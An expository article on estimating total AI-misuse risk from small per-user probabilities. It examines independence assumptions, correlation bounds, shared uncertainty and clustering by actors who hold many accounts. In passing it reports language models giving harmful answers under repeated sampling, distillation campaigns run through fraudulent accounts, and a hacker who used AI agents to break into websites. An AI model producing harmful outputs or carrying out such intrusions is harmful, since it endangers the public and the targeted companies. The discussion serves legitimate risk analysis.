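# Independence assumptions in compounding small per-user misuse probabilities into total risk

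## What does the one-minus-product calculation say, and what does it assume?

The one-minus-product calculation is a formula from elementary probability that gives the chance of an unlikely event happening at least once across many separate opportunities. Engineers use it for machines with thousands of parts, any one of which may fail. Writers on AI safety use it for misuse, meaning the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, such as a biological attack or a large cyberattack. They treat each user as an opportunity and use the large number of users and each user's very small chance of causing serious harm in a given year to calculate the probability that at least one of them will.

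If p is the probability that one user causes a specified harm in a specified period, here a year, and n is the number of users, the formula is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 100 million users, each with a one-in-100-million chance of causing the harm in a year, it gives 63%. These are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and nobody has measured such a small chance of misuse. The result is large for such a small p, but well below the 100% that some readers may expect because n times p is exactly one.

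### Where the formula comes from

The chance of not rolling a six in one throw of a die is 5/6. The chance of rolling no six in four throws is 5/6 × 5/6 × 5/6 × 5/6, or about 48%, so the chance of at least one six is about 52%. Subtracting the chance of no six from one is easier than adding up all the ways to roll at least one, because rolling no six is a single case.

The same calculation applies to users. One user fails to cause the harm with probability 1 − p. Two users both fail with probability (1 − p)², and all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Subtracting that from one gives the at-least-one probability, the chance that one or more users succeed in the period.

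Multiplying the probabilities assumes that users' outcomes are independent, meaning that learning whether one user succeeded doesn't change the probability that another did. Dice throws are independent because one throw has no effect on the next.

Some AI settings also meet the independence assumption. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained language models and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it was randomly sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. The software makes these samples independent by drawing each one afresh from the same distribution, but no comparable mechanism makes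 people independent of one another.

For very large n there is a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p when p is small, so (1 − p)^n is almost exactly e^(−np), where e is the constant 2.718. The at-least-one probability becomes

1 − e^(−np).

The error is negligible in the running example, where the exponent is off by about five parts in a billion. In the shortcut, n and p matter only through their product, so the result is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, whenever n times p equals one. The exact calculation gives 65% for ten people with a one-in-ten chance each, 63.4% for a hundred with one in a hundred, and 63.2% for 100 million with one in 100 million.

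Now hold p at one in 100 million and change the number of users.

| Users (n) | n × p | Chance of at least one success in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 10 | 99.995% |

At the top of the table, ten times the users means nearly ten times the probability. Further down, the probability grows more slowly than the user count. It passes 50% at about 69 million users and 99% at about 460 million, and beyond that extra users barely raise it because it cannot exceed 100%.

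If users are independent, it barely matters that they don't all have the same p. When each person has a different chance, the calculation becomes one minus the product of the separate (1 − p) terms, which is how *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines aggregate risk across queries to a model. As long as no single chance is large, only the sum of the chances matters. Suppose 99,999,000 of the 100 million users would never hurt anyone and the other 1,000 each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so. The sum is still one, and the answer is still 63%. So p is best read as an average over a population in which nearly everybody's true chance may be zero.

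### Expected count and at-least-one probability

The middle column of the table shows the product of n and p, called the expected count and written λ (the Greek letter lambda). It is the average number of successes per period. In the running example, λ is one success a year.

If users are independent and successes average one a year, about 37% of years would have no success, 37% would have exactly one, 18% would have two, and 8% would have three or more. These figures follow the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events. The average can be one even though the chance of any success in a given year is 63%, because years with two or more successes offset the years with none.

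Even people who know the subject well can confuse the expected number of harmful outputs with the probability of at least one. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues consider a model that receives a million queries a day, each with at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. They conclude that on average the model would produce at least one harmful output a day, and they support this by writing 1 − (1 − ε)^n ≈ nε = 1, with ε in the role of p. The right-hand side is the expected count, which is one. The left-hand side is the probability of at least one harmful output, which is 63% when ε is exactly one in a million. The approximation is good when nε is small. At nε = 0.01 the two sides agree to within half a percent, but at 1 they are far apart. The paper's estimation method doesn't depend on the footnote, but the mistake is easy to make, and it treats an average of one harmful output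 a day as a certainty of at least one every day.

The expected number of successes, unlike the probability of at least one, can be calculated without assuming independence. If each user scores 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, a user's average score is p, and the total number of successes is the sum of the scores. The average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages, even when the scores are correlated. So the expected count is λ = np whether the users are strangers, members of one group, or all dependent on the same chance event.

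The at-least-one probability is another matter. Take two people who each have a 10% chance of success.

- If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.
- If they stand or fall together, because both depend on the same stolen password, say, it is 10%.
- If only one of them can ever succeed, because the first success closes the opening for the other, it is 20%.

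The expected count is 0.2 in all three cases, but the successes are distributed differently. When the two always succeed or fail together, successes come in pairs, so there are more occasions with none. In the third case, the probability of at least one success reaches its maximum, which is the sum of the individual chances. Adding up everyone's chance therefore gives an upper bound on the risk of at least one attack, with no assumption about links, but it gives no useful lower bound.

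### The calculation in use

*Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (Cooper, 2013) applies this reasoning to the puzzle that intelligent life ought to be common in the universe, yet nobody has found a trace of it. The paper proposes that every civilization that reaches the space age soon learns to engineer its own biology, and is then destroyed when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. If anyone could be that individual, the calculation would have to include the whole population. As an illustration with invented numbers, each of 10 billion people might have a one-in-ten-million (10^−7) chance per year of doing this.

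With those figures, the formula gives a λ of 1,000 a year, so the average wait for the first success is under nine hours. The chance of surviving a year is e^(−1000), which has more than 400 zeros after the decimal point. In this range, the model is no longer sensitive to its inputs. If p were a hundred times smaller, the yearly chance of destruction would still be 99.995%. Using 10 billion settled the conclusion, because it assumes that every living person might cause the catastrophe.

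Sotos worked with a much narrower head count. Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, counted only E entities, those with the means to end a civilization, and gave each a yearly chance P of doing so. The probability that the civilization survives y years is then

(1 − P)^(Ey).

This is the product in the one-minus-product calculation, before it is subtracted from one, with years added to the exponent. Setting it equal to one half gives the median survival time, by which half of such civilizations have ended. That time is about 0.7/(EP), where 0.7 is the approximate natural logarithm of 2. With E = 10^4 and P = 10^−7, EP is one in a thousand per year, so the risk reaches 1% in about ten years and the median survival time is roughly 700 years.

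That P is the same one-in-ten-million chance as in the illustration with 10 billion people. The median rises from a few hours to seven centuries only because the head count is a million times smaller. So the first question when applying the formula to AI is whether n should include everyone with an account or only the people who both could and might misuse it.

Sotos used data from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to inform the biotechnology side of the model, and estimated a median survival time for human civilization of decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about psychology and society. In the model, only one civilization in 10^24 would remain after 80 median lifetimes, because half are lost in each. In the example above, that would take about 55,000 years, with E and P constant throughout.

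Using Ey as the exponent also assumes that people and years are interchangeable, so 10,000 people over ten years carry the same risk as 100,000 people in one year. This treats each person's successive years as independent, so someone who has done nothing for nine years counts as just as dangerous in the tenth as in the first.

### Does Amodei's argument rely on independence?

The best-known recent version of the argument contains no formula. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that AI could let ordinary malicious people carry out attacks that have so far required rare expertise. The Axios column *Behind the Curtain*, which had an advance copy, quoted the key passage among the essay's main warnings.

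Amodei's argument starts from a correlation between traits within each person. Mass killing takes both motive and ability, and he thinks people with one tend to lack the other, since someone able to release a plague is probably a disciplined scientist with a career to lose. AI would break that pattern by giving the ability to people who have only the motive. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 10,000 has the motive and one in 10,000 has the ability. If the traits are unrelated, 100 million users would include about one person with both. If people with one trait tend to lack the other, the expected number is lower. If AI makes everyone able, it is 10,000. In Sotos's terms, Amodei fears a sudden rise in E.

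Amodei then argues that there may be many such people and that, given easy means, "sooner or later one of them will do it". He considers the best objection to be that bad actors may simply not want to use what AI offers. A biological attack might infect the attacker, does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people, is hard to aim, and could take months of patience. Amodei grants that this objection may be right but calls it flimsy protection, because motives change, ideological terrorists do spend months preparing attacks, and the motive "only has to materialize once". He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen immediately after it becomes widely possible. But "added up across millions of people and a few years of time", he sees a serious risk of a major attack, with casualties potentially in the millions.

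The bet and the warning are compatible. If λ were 0.1 a year, the formula would give 9.5% in the first year and 39% over five. A person could sensibly bet against the first and lose sleep over the second. (These figures are an illustration. Amodei gives none.)

The passage needs a weaker assumption than the formula's independence. "Added up" describes the expected count, which doesn't depend on independence at all. Going from that count to a serious risk of at least one attack requires only that the expected successes not be concentrated in a few unlikely scenarios. Amodei's own best objection describes such a concentration, since the reasons he lists for not wanting a biological attack would apply to most potential attackers at once. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the objection is right and no one ever tries, and a 20% chance that it is wrong and five successes follow over the next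 few years. The expected count is one, as in the running example, but the chance of at least one attack is about 20%, compared with 63% under independence.

Twenty percent is still a serious risk when the harm is millions of deaths, so Amodei's conclusion still holds. The "sooner or later" claim is less well supported. Eventual near-certainty requires that each year's chance, given that nothing has happened so far, stays above some fixed level. In the 80% branch, the yearly chance is always zero, and each year in which nothing happens makes that branch more likely.

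He also does not treat attackers as unconnected. In a footnote, he describes styles of mass murder as a kind of fad. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, and he attributes the shift to copying because no change in technology explains it. If attackers copy one another, you can infer a good deal about the next attacker from learning that one has succeeded. The passage is more fairly read as a claim that the sum is large and the links between attackers are too weak to keep the total risk low than as a use of the formula. That claim could well be true, but it is harder to check than a calculation because it depends on the strength of the links, which the essay does not estimate.

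### The assumptions

Anyone who moves from a tiny p to a 63% chance of disaster, or to 99.995%, takes four things for granted.

1. Users are separate actors. An actor is the person or group behind an attempt, and one actor may hold many accounts. If the 100 million users are really 50 million people with two accounts each, and the one-in-100-million chance belongs to the person, λ falls to 0.5 and the at-least-one probability to 39%.

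2. Their chances are unlinked. Users of one AI system share its safeguards and its weaknesses, they read the same news, and they run into the same practical obstacles outside the system. Any of these can make successes arrive together or not at all.

3. The per-user probability is known, and it stays the same as n grows. Neither half is safe. A full year without a success is little help in pinning p down, since the running example would produce one 37% of the time. Small changes in circumstances can matter a lot: Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Better models move p as well. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that language models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. Doubling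 p in the running example takes 63% to 86%, and tripling it gives 95%. Growth in users can work the other way. If the people who want to do harm signed up early, the next 900 million users raise n and lower the average p, and λ stays where it was.

4. The first success stands for the whole harm. This suits Cooper's pathogen, after which there is nobody left for a second attacker to kill. It suits fraud or ransomware badly. With a billion users the at-least-one probability is 99.995%, and that figure covers a year with one successful attack and a year with twenty.

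## How much can links between users change the answer?

Links between users can lower the at-least-one probability by many orders of magnitude but can raise it only a little. In the running example, the one-minus-product calculation gives 63%. Depending on how users are linked, the true figure could be anywhere from one in 100 million to 100% with the same individual chances.

### Bounds that hold for any links

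The lower bound on the probability that at least one user succeeds is the largest p of any user, because that user's success alone is enough.

The upper bound is the expected count λ, the sum of everyone's p. A year with any successes adds one or more to the running total, and a year with none adds nothing, so the share of years with a success can't exceed the average number of successes per year. No probability exceeds 1 either, so

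largest single p ≤ at-least-one probability ≤ the smaller of 1 and the sum of all p.

Both extremes can occur. Suppose each user is assigned a stretch of a line one unit long, and the length of the stretch is that user's p. Each year, a point lands on the line at random, and every user whose stretch it hits succeeds. Each user's chance of success is then p, wherever the stretches lie. If all the stretches start at the left end, they overlap, and the chance that at least one user succeeds is the largest p. If they lie end to end, that chance is the sum of the p's, up to a maximum of 1 when the stretches cover the whole line.

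In the running example, if the stretches overlap completely, all 100 million users succeed together, on average once in 100 million years. If the stretches are laid end to end, exactly one user succeeds every year. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) uses this second arrangement to show how far the probability calculated under independence can fall below the true one. Neither arrangement closely resembles how real people behave, but they set the lower and upper limits on the chance that at least one user succeeds in a given year.

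### Why independence can understate by at most 1.58

For x between 0 and 1, 1 − x is at most e^(−x). The product of the users' (1 − p) terms is therefore at most e^(−λ), so the independent figure is at least 1 − e^(−λ).

Links between users can raise the true risk to at most about 1.58 times the independent figure. If λ is 1 or more, the upper bound is 100% and the independent figure is at least 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%. If λ is below 1, the upper bound is λ. The curve 1 − e^(−λ) flattens as it rises from zero at λ = 0 to 63.2% at λ = 1, so between those points it lies above the straight line joining them, which has height 0.632λ. In both cases, the independent figure is at least 63.2% of the upper bound, so the true risk is at most 1/0.632, or e/(e − 1), times the independent figure.

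With p fixed at one in 100 million, the bounds look like this.

| Users | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible | Largest understatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.000001% | 0.995% | 1% | 1.005 times |
| 10 million | 0.000001% | 9.5% | 10% | 1.05 times |
| 100 million | 0.000001% | 63% | 100% | 1.58 times |
| 1 billion | 0.000001% | 99.995% | 100% | 1.00005 times |

Assuming independence can understate the at-least-one probability most when λ is one, as it is in the running example. With far fewer or far more users, it can hardly understate the probability. There is no comparable limit on how much it can overstate it. In the third row, the independent figure is 63 million times the lowest possible value.

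Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2009), in *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization*, introduced the name "correlation gap" for the ratio of the worst-case result under any links to the result under independence. They considered planners who know how likely each customer is to need a service but not how the customers' needs are linked. They proved that the gap is at most 1.58 for any cost that shows diminishing returns, meaning that a further event never adds more to a large set of events than to a smaller one. The probability of at least one success is such a cost, since successes after the first add nothing, and they used it to show that the 1.58 limit cannot be lowered.

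The 1.58 limit does not hold for costs that accelerate. In one of the paper's examples, each of n customers has a 50% chance of needing one unit of capacity. The planner buys n − 1 units in advance at 1 each, and a last-minute unit costs 2^n. If the customers are independent, all of them need capacity with probability 1/2^n, and the expected cost is n. If either all of them or none of them need it, the planner has to buy the last unit half the time. With 20 customers, this raises the expected cost from 20 to more than 524,000. So the limit applies to the chance of at least one successful attack, but not to the damage from many at once, which can grow faster than the number of attacks.

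Checking every pair of users for links would not rule out the full factor of 1.58 either. Suppose that in nearly every year exactly one of the n users succeeds, with each equally likely to be the one. With probability 1/n² everybody succeeds at once, and with probability 1/n − 1/n² nobody does. Each user then succeeds with probability 1/n and any two both succeed with probability 1/n², so every pair is independent. Yet with 100 million users, the probability that at least one succeeds is 99.999999%. Ramachandra and Natarajan worked out the highest value this probability can take when every pair is independent, and this arrangement reaches it.

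The same problem affects other quantities with diminishing returns. Researchers had conjectured that the worst case under any links is at most 4/3 of the worst case when every pair of events is independent. An AI-assisted counterexample with five events disproved this. *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence* (Ramachandra, 2026) then proved that 4/3 is the correct limit for four events, but that the ratio rises to 1.58 as the number of events grows. An analyst who assumes independent pairs but allows every other kind of link can therefore understate the worst case by a factor of up to 1.58.

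### Links that make successes come together

The direction of the error depends on whether successes tend to occur together or to make one another less likely. In a 1966 Boeing research report, *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, Esary, Proschan and Walkup gave a condition that determines the direction. They developed the general theory in a 1967 journal article, *Association of Random Variables, with Applications*.

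The users are positively associated if there is no negative correlation between any two scores that never fall when one more user succeeds. For example, one score might record whether a particular user succeeded, and the other whether more than ten users did.

For positively associated users, the independent figure is an upper bound on the at-least-one probability. The proof is short:

- The condition also holds when you count failures instead of successes. Whether user 1 failed and whether everybody else failed are two scores that can only rise with more failures, so they are not negatively correlated.
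- The chance that everyone fails is therefore at least the chance that user 1 fails times the chance that all the others fail.
- Splitting off user 2 in the same way, then user 3 and so on, ends with the product of all the (1 − p) terms.

A year without a success is therefore at least as likely as it would be under independence. In the running example, the probability of at least one success can be anything up to 63%.

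Nobody could check every pair of scores for 100 million people, but Esary and colleagues also proved that independent quantities are associated, and that scores are associated if they never fall when associated quantities rise. So users' outcomes are associated if they depend on independent factors, some private and some shared, and each factor pushes everyone it affects in the same direction. Private factors include a user's skill and luck. A leaked method for getting around an AI system's safeguards is a shared factor, since it helps some users and hinders none.

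The condition can fail when a factor helps some users and hinders others. For example, if one user's success leads the developer to close the gap that made it possible, closing the gap lowers everyone else's chances.

The probability that at least one user succeeds can be well above 63% even when every pair of users is positively correlated. In the arrangement with independent pairs, doubling the tiny probability that everybody succeeds at once, and adjusting the rest to keep each p the same, makes every pair positively correlated. The at-least-one probability still rounds to 100%. These users are not associated, because if you learn that one succeeded, you can be almost sure that nobody else did.

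Esary and colleagues wanted the result for estimating the reliability of machines. A minimal cut is a smallest set of components whose joint failure brings a system down, so the system works as long as every cut has at least one working component. Cuts often share components, so their failures are not independent. Engineers can still multiply the probabilities that each cut has a working component, and if the components are associated, the product is never higher than the system's true reliability. Their report calls this error conservative, which is what engineers usually want. If users are positively associated, the 63% is conservative in the same sense, because it is never lower than the true risk.

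Joag-Dev and Proschan, in *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications*, studied the opposite kind of link, which arises in sampling without replacement because each item drawn leaves fewer for later draws. Attackers competing for a fixed number of openings would be linked in a similar way, and the total risk calculated by assuming independence would be too low, by a factor of at most 1.58. Joag-Dev and Proschan also found both kinds of link together in models of categorical data. Both could easily occur among AI users, who share the same safeguards but may also reduce one another's opportunities.

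### Doubt that all users share

Users can act quite separately and still be linked in the sense that matters here. Suppose nobody knows whether a certain route to serious harm works at all with current AI systems. There is a 10% chance that it works, in which case every user's p is 10^−7, and a 90% chance that it doesn't, in which case every user's p is zero. The average p is 10^−8, as in the running example, and λ is still one success a year. The at-least-one probability is now

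0.1 × (1 − e^(−10)) + 0.9 × 0 ≈ 10%.

If the route works, the expected number of successes is ten a year, and at least one is almost certain. If it doesn't work, there are none. Using the average p in the one-minus-product calculation gives a 63% chance of at least one success a year, more than six times the correct figure of about 10%.

Users' outcomes are independent once we know whether the route works. Until then they are linked, because a single success would prove that it works and raise our estimate of every other user's chance tenfold, from 10^−8 to 10^−7.

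This link gives any two users a correlation of about nine in 100 million, which a study of individual users is unlikely to detect. It matters because 100 million users form about 5 × 10^15 pairs. If every pair were exactly independent, the average count of misuses would be 1 and the average squared count about 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the probability of at least one misuse would then be at least 1²/2, or 50%. With the shared doubt, the average squared count is 11, and the minimum drops to 1²/11, or about 9%.

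Adding years hardly raises the probability. If the route worked, somebody would almost certainly have succeeded in the first year, so a year without a success lowers the chance that it works from 10% to about five in a million. The chance of at least one success over ten years is therefore still 10%, as long as nothing changes whether the route works. Treating users and years as independent would put that ten-year chance at 99.995%.

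To generalize, let q be the chance that the harm is possible at all, and let λ be the expected count averaged over both cases. If the harm is possible, the expected count is λ/q, so the at-least-one probability is

q(1 − e^(−λ/q)).

The part in brackets never exceeds 1, so the result never exceeds q, however many users there are.

| Chance that the harm is possible (q) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
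|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the column for λ = 0.1, even a 50% chance that the harm is impossible barely changes the answer. Shared doubt has a large effect only when λ is about as large as q or larger. That is exactly the situation in which people usually argue that harm is nearly certain because there are so many users.

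The strict ceiling depends on p being exactly zero in the safe case, and real doubt is seldom so clear-cut. A common way to model smoother doubt is the gamma distribution, a family of curves for quantities that can't be negative. Its shape parameter, a, controls the spread, and the standard deviation is the mean divided by the square root of a. If the true expected count follows a gamma distribution with mean λ, averaging the chance of no success over that distribution gives (1 + λ/a)^(−a). The at-least-one probability is then

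1 − (1 + λ/a)^(−a).

The smaller a is, the more doubt there is. When a is very large, there is hardly any doubt, and the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−λ).

| | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt | 63% | 99.995% | nearly 100% |
| a = 1 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| a = 0.1 | 21% | 37% | 50% |

With a = 0.1, the standard deviation is about three times the mean. Even when the mean is one success a year, the true rate has a 50% chance of being below 0.006 a year. Most of the expected count comes from a small chance that the rate is very high.

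In this version the probability has no ceiling below 1, but it rises very slowly. With a = 0.1, once λ is well above a, each tenfold increase in λ removes about a fifth of the remaining chance of no success. To reach 90%, λ would have to be about a billion successes a year, ten times the number of users in the running example, whereas under independence a λ of 2.3 is enough.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) applies the same reasoning to the puzzle of why we see no other civilizations. The usual argument multiplies a small chance per star by a vast number of stars, as the misuse argument multiplies a small chance per user by a vast number of users. In the paper's simplest example, the chance per star is the product of nine unknown factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to its average of 0.1 gives a chance of one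 in a billion per star, or 100 expected civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy is then 3.7 × 10^−44.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" multiplies nine factors to get the chance of intelligent life arising at each star. With the factors drawn at random from their ranges, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time. The average chance per star was the same as with fixed factors, but all the stars shared the same nine draws, and a few low values are enough to make the product tiny.

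The second calculation in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" used the Drake equation, a formula for the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy. It multiplied one randomly chosen published estimate for each factor and repeated this many times. The average result was 53 million civilizations, even though 30% of the results were below one. An estimate of p for AI misuse can mislead in the same way if it multiplies several guesses, such as the chance that a user wants to do harm, the chance that the safeguards fail and the chance that the plan works. Uncertainty about those guesses applies to all users at once.

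These comparisons all hold the average p fixed, but people who estimate p often give their single best guess, which can be far lower than the average. Suppose an analyst's best guess for p is 10^−10, which makes λ 0.01 and the at-least-one probability about 1%. If the analyst also thinks there is a 10% chance that p is 10^−7, the at-least-one probability is about 11%. Shared uncertainty about p lowers the at-least-one probability compared with using the average p, but can raise it considerably compared with using the most likely p.

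### Does variation in P always shorten survival?

The survival model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* gives each of E entities the same yearly chance P of ending their civilization. Sotos argues that if P varied around its mean, survival would always be shorter, so the model's gloomy results are a civilization's "best-case outcome". This is correct if the entities have different, known chances, but if they all share one unknown P, uncertainty about P makes expected survival longer.

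Two entities with an average P of 0.5 are enough to show the difference.

| The two entities' chances | Chance that the civilization survives the year |
|---|---|
| Both have P = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% |
| One has P = 0.9 and the other P = 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% |
| Both have 0.9 or both have 0.1, with equal probability | (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 41% |

The drop from 25% to 9% follows from the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. For a given sum, a product of positive numbers is largest when the numbers are equal. The survival probability is a product of (1 − P) terms. Fixing the average P fixes the sum of those terms, so any differences between entities make the product smaller. Sotos gives the extreme case, in which one entity has P = 1. Its term is zero, so the civilization can't survive however harmless the others are.

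Differences between entities also make the number of triggers more predictable. *The Poisson Binomial Distribution* (Tang and Tang, 2019) gives the variance of the count when independent trials have different probabilities. It equals the variance for equal probabilities with the same average, minus the sum of the squared differences from that average. For the two entities, the variance falls from 0.5 to 0.18 when their chances change from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1. Because the average stays the same and the count varies less, fewer years have no trigger. *Bernoulli Trials, Poisson Trials, Surprising Variances, and Jensen's Inequality* (Nedelman and Wallenius, 1986) reports that many authors have found this surprising, since one would expect variety among the trials to add variety to the result.

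In Sotos's model, known differences between entities hardly matter when P is small. Concentrating the risk from 10,000 entities at 10^−7 per year each into a single entity at 10^−3 per year shortens the median survival time of 693 years by about four months.

The rise from 25% to 41% in the table comes from Jensen's inequality. If a curve bends upward, the average of its heights at several points is at least its height at the average point. *Random Variables and Expectation (III)*, a set of lecture notes by Díaz, Serna and Martínez (2023), proves this by comparing the curve with its tangent at the average point. The curve never dips below the tangent, and the average of the tangent's heights at those points equals its height at the average point, where it touches the curve.

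Survival after y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), which curves upward as P varies when Ey is greater than 1. For the two entities over one year, survival is (1 − P)², which is 0.25 at P = 0.5. Lowering P to 0.1 raises survival by 0.56, to 0.81, while raising P to 0.9 lowers it by only 0.24, to 0.01. The average of those two outcomes is 0.41, which is higher than the 0.25 at the average P. Sotos says that survival falls because the exponent is positive, but when the entities share the same uncertain P, an exponent above 1 makes average survival higher than survival at the average P.

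Even modest uncertainty about a P shared by all entities changes Sotos's survival times more than the most extreme known differences between entities. If P is equally likely to be 0.5 × 10^−7 for all 10,000 entities or 1.5 × 10^−7 for all of them, the median survival time rises from 693 years to about 765. If instead there is a 10% chance that P is 10^−6 for all of them and a 90% chance that it is zero, there is no median, because 90% of such civilizations never end this way.

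This happens only if the doubt is shared. If a separate coin toss decides whether each of the two entities has 0.9 or 0.1, the chance of surviving the year is 25% again, the same as if both had 0.5. Sotos's claim therefore depends on how much of the doubt about P concerns particular people and how much concerns facts that affect everyone, such as how hard a civilization-ending weapon is to make. Nobody knows facts of the second kind about a technology that doesn't yet exist, so a uniform P is not the best case.

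## Are many accounts and attempts really many separate chances?

The running example has 100 million users, but AI companies count accounts, which don't match one-to-one with people or with attempts to do harm. One actor can open hundreds of accounts and try thousands of times. Accounts are most closely linked when the same person runs them, so counting each account or try as a separate chance in the one-minus-product calculation can make the result far too high. The result can also be too low, because many people can use one account.

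### Matching the rate to the count

The expected count λ is the chance per unit multiplied by the number of units. The unit can be an account, an actor or an attempt, but it must be the same in both.

The numbers of exchanges, accounts and organizations behind them can differ enormously. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives all three counts for the same activity, though it concerns companies training weaker models on a stronger model's answers, not physical harm. Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. That is an average of 8,000 accounts per laboratory and about 670 exchanges per account. But MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000, while Moonshot made 3.4 million through only hundreds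 of accounts.

Suppose, for illustration, that each laboratory had a 10% chance of obtaining a useful copy. For three independent laboratories, the expected number of copies is 0.3 and the chance of at least one is 27%. An analyst who multiplied the same 10% by 24,000 accounts would expect 2,400 copies and treat at least one as certain. That expected count is wrong because the analyst applied a chance per laboratory to a number of accounts. Links between users could not cause this error alone.

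Dividing all accounts by the average number per person doesn't fix this, because people who expect a ban have more reason than anyone else to hold many accounts. Attackers can average thousands of accounts each while the average across all users stays close to one. Among 100 million accounts, for example, 24,000 are only about one in 4,200, too few to change the overall average noticeably.

The accounts in each campaign also behaved like a single actor. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent their traffic in coordinated patterns. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, a switch that thousands of unconnected customers would not have made together.

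Attempts and victims can outnumber actors just as heavily. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, describes one Chinese-speaking hacker who set AI agents to work on e-commerce sites in four countries from September 25, 2026. By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into sites belonging to more than 100 companies. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge who had found the hacker's exposed control software and watched the operation, put the cost at roughly $5,000, or about $50 per break-in. Some of the sites were minor, and Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, so the break-ins should not all be counted as disasters, but they all depended on one person's decision to start.

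### The clustering correction

Even when the rate and the count match, so that λ is right, the at-least-one probability will be too high if the successes come in batches from the same actors. Let c be the mean number of successes per successful actor. If there are λ successes a year on average, there must be λ/c successful actors a year on average. When actors are independent of one another and each is unlikely to succeed, the chance that none of them does is e^(−λ/c). The at-least-one probability is therefore

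1 − e^(−λ/c).

If the 100 million users in the running example are accounts, and a successful actor typically succeeds through 20 of them, then c is 20 and the formula gives a 4.9% chance of at least one success in a year, compared with 63% for independent accounts. The expected count is still one success a year, because an average of 0.05 successful actors a year times 20 successes each is one. About 95 years in 100 would have no successes, and the other five would average slightly more than 20 each.

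λ should be divided by c, the number of successes per successful actor, rather than by the number of accounts per actor. Someone who holds 8,000 accounts and succeeds once has a c of 1. If that success also ends the campaign, the chances of the 8,000 accounts add up to the actor's own chance of succeeding, and λ needs no division.

The probabilist David Aldous developed this way of reasoning, the Poisson clumping heuristic, in a 1989 book. When events come in clumps, the number of clumps often follows a Poisson distribution even though the number of events does not, so the calculation should count clumps. Chen and Röllin (2013), in *Approximating dependent rare events*, give the example of large earthquakes, which often set off several more.

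Coin tossing allows an exact check. In 1,033 tosses of a fair coin, there are 1,024 places where a run of ten heads could start. Each has a chance of one in 1,024, so the expected count is one, as in the running example. The places are not independent, since a run of twelve heads contains three of them. Treating them as independent gives a 63% chance of at least one run. Half the runs that reach ten heads go on to eleven, a quarter to twelve, and so on, so the average clump contains 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 starting places. With c = 2, the correction gives 39.3%, close to the exact answer of 39.5%.

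Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon (1990), in *Poisson Approximation and the Chen-Stein Method*, analyzed such runs of heads and showed how to bound the error of the Poisson approximation. One approach is to count a run only when a tail comes just before it, so that each clump counts once. For misuse, the equivalent is to count each successful actor once.

Chen and Röllin list what the full model needs: the number of clumps should be roughly Poisson, the clumps should be roughly independent, and their sizes should follow similar distributions. The size condition matters for predicting the total number of successes but not the chance of at least one, because a clump of any size is enough. That chance does depend on whether the clumps are independent. If nobody knows whether a route to harm works at all, that uncertainty also makes different actors' outcomes correlated, and the true probability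 of at least one success can be lower still.

Engineers use the same formula. *Stochastic MPC under Heavy-Tailed Disturbances* (Ye and Tang, 2026) studies automatic controllers that must keep a system, such as a pair of chemical reactors, within safe limits. A large shock can push the system over a limit for several time steps in a row, so violations cluster. With N steps and a chance ε of a violation at each, the paper gives the probability of at least one violation as about 1 − e^(−θNε), where Nε is the expected number of violations and 1/θ is the mean length of a cluster, which corresponds to c.

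The effect depends on how many successes the year would bring on average.

| Successes per successful actor (c) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% | nearly 100% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

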